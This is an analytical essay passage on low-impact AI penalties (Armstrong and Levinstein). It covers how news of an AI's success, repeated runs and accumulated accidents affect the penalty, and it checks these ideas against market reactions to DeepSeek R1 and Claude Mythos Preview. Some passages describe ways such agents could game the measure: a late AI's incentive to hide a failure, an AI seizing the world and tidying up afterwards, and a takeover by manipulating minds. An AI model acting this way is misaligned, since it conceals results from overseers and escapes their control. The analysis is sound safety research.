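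In the funding example, the probability of funding is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the officials' belief that the AI works. Suppose the officials follow Laplace's rule, every AI that starts succeeds, and the officials learn nothing from a blocked start signal. R is then 0.4 × 1/6, or about 0.067, for the first run and about 0.00004 for the hundredth. All the runs together raise the probability of funding from 0.3 to almost 0.5.

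At a weight μ of 10, the first AI has a penalty of 0.67. This is less than the 1 it can gain from its goal, so it makes its paperclip, and so does every AI after it. Each run therefore passes as low-impact, although a single AI penalised for the whole programme, with its goal still capped at 1, would have a penalty of almost 2 and would do nothing.

At a μ of 20, the first AI's penalty is 1.33, so it refuses. People still haven't seen a success, so the second AI is in the same position and also refuses. The programme therefore never reaches the later runs that nobody would notice.

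Committing in advance to later runs can reduce the first AI's penalty. If everyone knows that a second AI will start tomorrow, blocking the first one only delays the news by a day. After N planned runs, people have seen N successes if this AI started and N − 1 if it didn't, so their estimates differ by 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The difference is the same whichever run was blocked, so with a million planned runs, the first AI affects the final estimate as little as the last. But this works only if R compares the world at the end of the programme. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong wanted the penalty to take the largest difference at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize the world and tidy it up afterwards. Under that rule, the day between the first two runs counts, and the first AI gets its full penalty again. Like replacement AIs, the later runs also shrink the penalty for real damage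 if they would do the same damage themselves.

As successes become routine, others learn more from a failure than from another success. After n successes, a failure lowers Laplace's estimate by (n + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)), which is n + 1 times as much as another success would raise it. On the hundredth run, a success adds 0.0001 and a failure subtracts almost 0.01. An AI this late in the programme has hardly any reason to hide that it made a paperclip, but a hundred times as much reason to hide that it failed to make one.

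### When every AI passes and the total does not

Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known problem that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together even if none does individually. The effect of news is limited because people can't become more than certain, but accidents can keep adding up. If each of a million runs carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, the risk adds almost nothing to any one AI's penalty, but the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. Running the AI a million times to make the news unremarkable would not be worth that risk.

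Their patch makes each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, much as Alice counted only the worlds in which Bob was off. This would undo the dilution, because an AI that leaves out every world containing an earlier success treats its own run as the first. In the funding example, its R would be 0.067 even if it were the millionth, and at a μ of 20 it would refuse to make a paperclip that nobody would have remarked on. The designers can have each AI take the others into account, which makes the news fade but lets small harms accumulate, or have it ignore them, which stops small harms from accumulating but also stops the news from fading.

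### How much it matters to know that the AI is on

An R of 0.067 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Armstrong and Levinstein offer a measure based on how useful it would be to know whether the AI came on. If the AI has a low impact, they reason, X should not stand out from a large number of other facts about the world. Their formula is

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′|S,X) − E(u′|S,¬X)|

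Here u′ is one of a large set of goals that somebody might have, and S is some facts compatible with both X and ¬X. E(u′|S,X) is the expected value of u′ given those facts and a running AI. The set of goals should include nearly everything people may care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could help to choose it. They exclude goals that refer directly to X, because somebody who wanted the AI to be on would find X important whatever the AI did.

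Suppose the goal is a pension fund's returns, scaled from 0 to 1. In this invented example, learning X changes the expected return by 0.02, and learning who will win the next election changes it by 0.05. X is then less informative than ordinary political news. The published formula gives only 0.02, so the designers have to add the comparison, for instance by dividing 0.02 by 0.05 to get 0.4.

Existence information counts in full here, because the fund's returns depend on how investors react to the AI. For the effect to fade, the designers have to treat the record of earlier successes as background that everyone already knows. If the record is instead one of the facts that S may include or omit, the maximum can fall on a selection that omits it. Without that record, X is much better evidence that such AIs work, and a late run may have a large R again.

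A ratio can also fall misleadingly. If AI becomes so important to the economy that the election now moves the expected return by 0.2, the ratio for X drops from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the AI affects the fund as much as before.

In 2012 Armstrong had encountered a more basic difficulty, which is that some facts are more important than others only to someone with a coarse view of the world. The name of the next US president seems more important than the species of a plant in his garden, but anyone tracking every particle would need both facts equally, because the plant disturbs its surroundings and the disturbance reaches the atoms of the sun within eight minutes. He also considered penalising an AI for changing which other facts matter. If no AI is coming, the election matters more than an obscure way to manipulate human minds with light and sound, but if an AI is trying to take over, the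 manipulation method matters more. Such a penalty would probably apply to existence information too, since the news that an AI works makes facts about chip factories more valuable.

### One agent measured against another

In 2015 Armstrong tried comparing the AI with other agents instead of with facts. He imagined an unrestrained AI that expands through space in pursuit of some goal. Any other agent with real influence would eventually get in its way, so if the expanding AI can ignore a low-impact agent, that agent probably has little influence. Nobody has to build the expanding AI, because the comparison only needs a possible event, Y, that would start it, with a probability close to 0.

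Armstrong required that knowing X matter far less than knowing Y, and that X matter about equally whether or not Y happened. He acknowledged that "far less" has no precise meaning. The first condition is too easy to meet, because even an AI that starts a war has little influence compared with one that fills the universe. What others learn from the agent's existence can violate the second condition. If the other AI has already shown that such machines work, the low-impact agent's success raises Laplace's estimate by 1/12 instead of 1/6, so X matters less when Y has happened.

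He suggested two smaller yardsticks. One is a weaker AI that people could easily thwart, and the other is a human being, whose importance the AI would judge by asking how the future would differ if that person died. The human yardstick is much stricter. Most people's deaths don't affect share prices, so the first AI of its kind would almost certainly fail the test, though a late one in a long series might pass. But a million AIs that each matter as much as one person could together matter as much as a large city.

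### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Announcements of real models give a rough check on whether people stop reacting as AI becomes common. The two models below are not low-impact agents, so they can show what an impact penalty might have to count, but not how an AI with such a penalty would behave.

DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, released its language model R1 on 20 January 2025 and claimed it performed on a par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a technical report and six smaller models derived from R1, under a licence that let anyone copy and sell them. The public could use R1 on DeepSeek's website that day, and programmers could use it for $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output.

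Specialists noticed at once. The wider public reaction peaked a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), and by 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store. Investors also reacted late. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the main price movements between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the app's adoption had circulated. On the 27th, shares in Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, closed 16.86 per cent lower. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to the Investing.com report *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

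The delay suggests that the news of R1's existence, public since the 20th, was not enough by itself to move the market. But the adoption figures and analyses were also existence information, because they were evidence that R1 had succeeded. They also drew attention to how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained the model. According to the study of market reactions, commentators attributed part of the fall to those efficiency claims rather than to what R1 could do. Investing.com linked the fall to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure, while StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* emphasised the threat to established companies. Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement".

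An investor might have sold because R1 worked, because it was cheap to train, because its low price threatened competitors, or because anyone could now run it. DeepSeek's release gave investors all these reasons at once, and the market study doesn't separate the release's effect from everything else that moved prices that week.

### Claude Mythos Preview, March and April 2026

People learned of Claude Mythos before almost anyone could use it. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) revealed in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the American AI company Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company confirmed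 that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. Outsiders could not download the model's weights, read a technical report or buy access.

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. By 15:15 GMT, CrowdStrike was down 5.4 per cent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5 per cent and Tenable 8.3 per cent, according to ShareCompare (2026). PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* relayed a Bloomberg report that traced the drop to the leak. These are part-day figures, and other news may have contributed. Still, the drop comes close to showing how investors react to learning only that a model exists, because they had a description of it but couldn't try it.

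Anthropic made the formal announcement on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan a general release. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had fallen in March, were among the partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

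Governments responded immediately. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos and possible similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out".

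The warning about similar models is a clear example of existence information, because one laboratory's success is evidence that others will soon do the same. Anthropic drew that inference in its announcement. But US officials had also talked to the company privately about what Mythos could do, so they were not responding only to the public news.

Some effects came from using the model. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The maintainers repaired both, but they needed the details of each flaw. Knowing that a powerful model existed would not have helped them find either one.

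| Reaction | What people had to go on | Was it a reaction to existence information? |
|---|---|---|
| R1's app tops the US store | A free app they could try | Mostly to use and price |
| Nvidia loses $589 billion | R1's success, cost, price, method and weights | Partly, in an unknown proportion |
| Security shares fall after the Mythos leak | A leaked description and a brief confirmation | Almost entirely |
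| Officials meet the banks about Mythos | Test findings, private talks and the prospect of similar models | Largely, but mixed with details of its abilities |
| Maintainers repair OpenBSD and FFmpeg | Details of particular flaws | No, to the model's findings |

Restricting access to Mythos limited what people could do with it but didn't prevent them from reacting to its existence. Complete isolation wouldn't prevent such a reaction either, once someone had described what the system could do.

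### One more run and one more release

Language models were already in wide use when Mythos appeared, and it was not the first with strong cyber skills. Nolan notes that in February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 showed it could find previously unknown software flaws. Analysts at the bank Berenberg wrote after the leak that the functions under discussion were not new in principle. If investors had simply been counting successes, as in Laplace's rule, they should have reacted less than they did.

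The rule assumes that all attempts are alike, but a more capable model is a different kind of attempt. A hundred reliable paperclip-makers provide little evidence about whether an AI can break into a bank. People may therefore restart the count for each new ability, and a success can then shift their beliefs as much as the first paperclip did. The limit of one half applies to a single question, so it doesn't usefully limit what people learn from a long series of new questions.

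R1 suggests that new capabilities are not the whole explanation. By DeepSeek's account, it matched a model that already existed. People were surprised by who had built it and how cheaply, and their surprise contributed to a record fall in Nvidia's value.

Later releases continued to move prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* compares R1 with Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and finds that investors reacted almost immediately to K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, fell 35.1 per cent over the period the study examines. Perhaps investors had learned from R1 to pay attention sooner, though two cases can't establish that. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by five companies and finds that shares more exposed to AI outperformed less exposed ones around those dates.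 This suggests that markets respond to more than the occasional sensational release, but an average across releases doesn't show whether the effect is shrinking.

Expectations should weaken the effect somewhat. If people already think the next model has a 90 per cent chance of gaining an ability, its success can raise their estimate by only 10 percentage points, even if no earlier model had that ability. Steady, well-publicised progress would therefore make new capabilities less informative, though people could still be surprised by when a capability arrived, how much it cost or who got there first. R1 and Mythos both brought surprises of this kind.

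Armstrong's prediction holds up much better for runs than for releases. Once R1's weights were public, anyone could start another copy, and people learned nothing about whether R1 worked when one more copy answered one more question. Access to Mythos-class models has also become more routine. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced a three-tier access programme for security professionals that includes Claude Mythos 5.1. An impact penalty on one more session with such a model would count very little existence information.

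Low-impact agents are less likely to go unnoticed in this way, because their proposed uses include testing AIs whose abilities nobody yet knows, and such tests are almost by definition first runs. A laboratory could begin with tasks that existing systems already do well, so that success would surprise nobody, but its owners would gain little that they couldn't buy elsewhere. Once they ask for something new, others can learn from the AI's success, and the impact measure counts that effect again.
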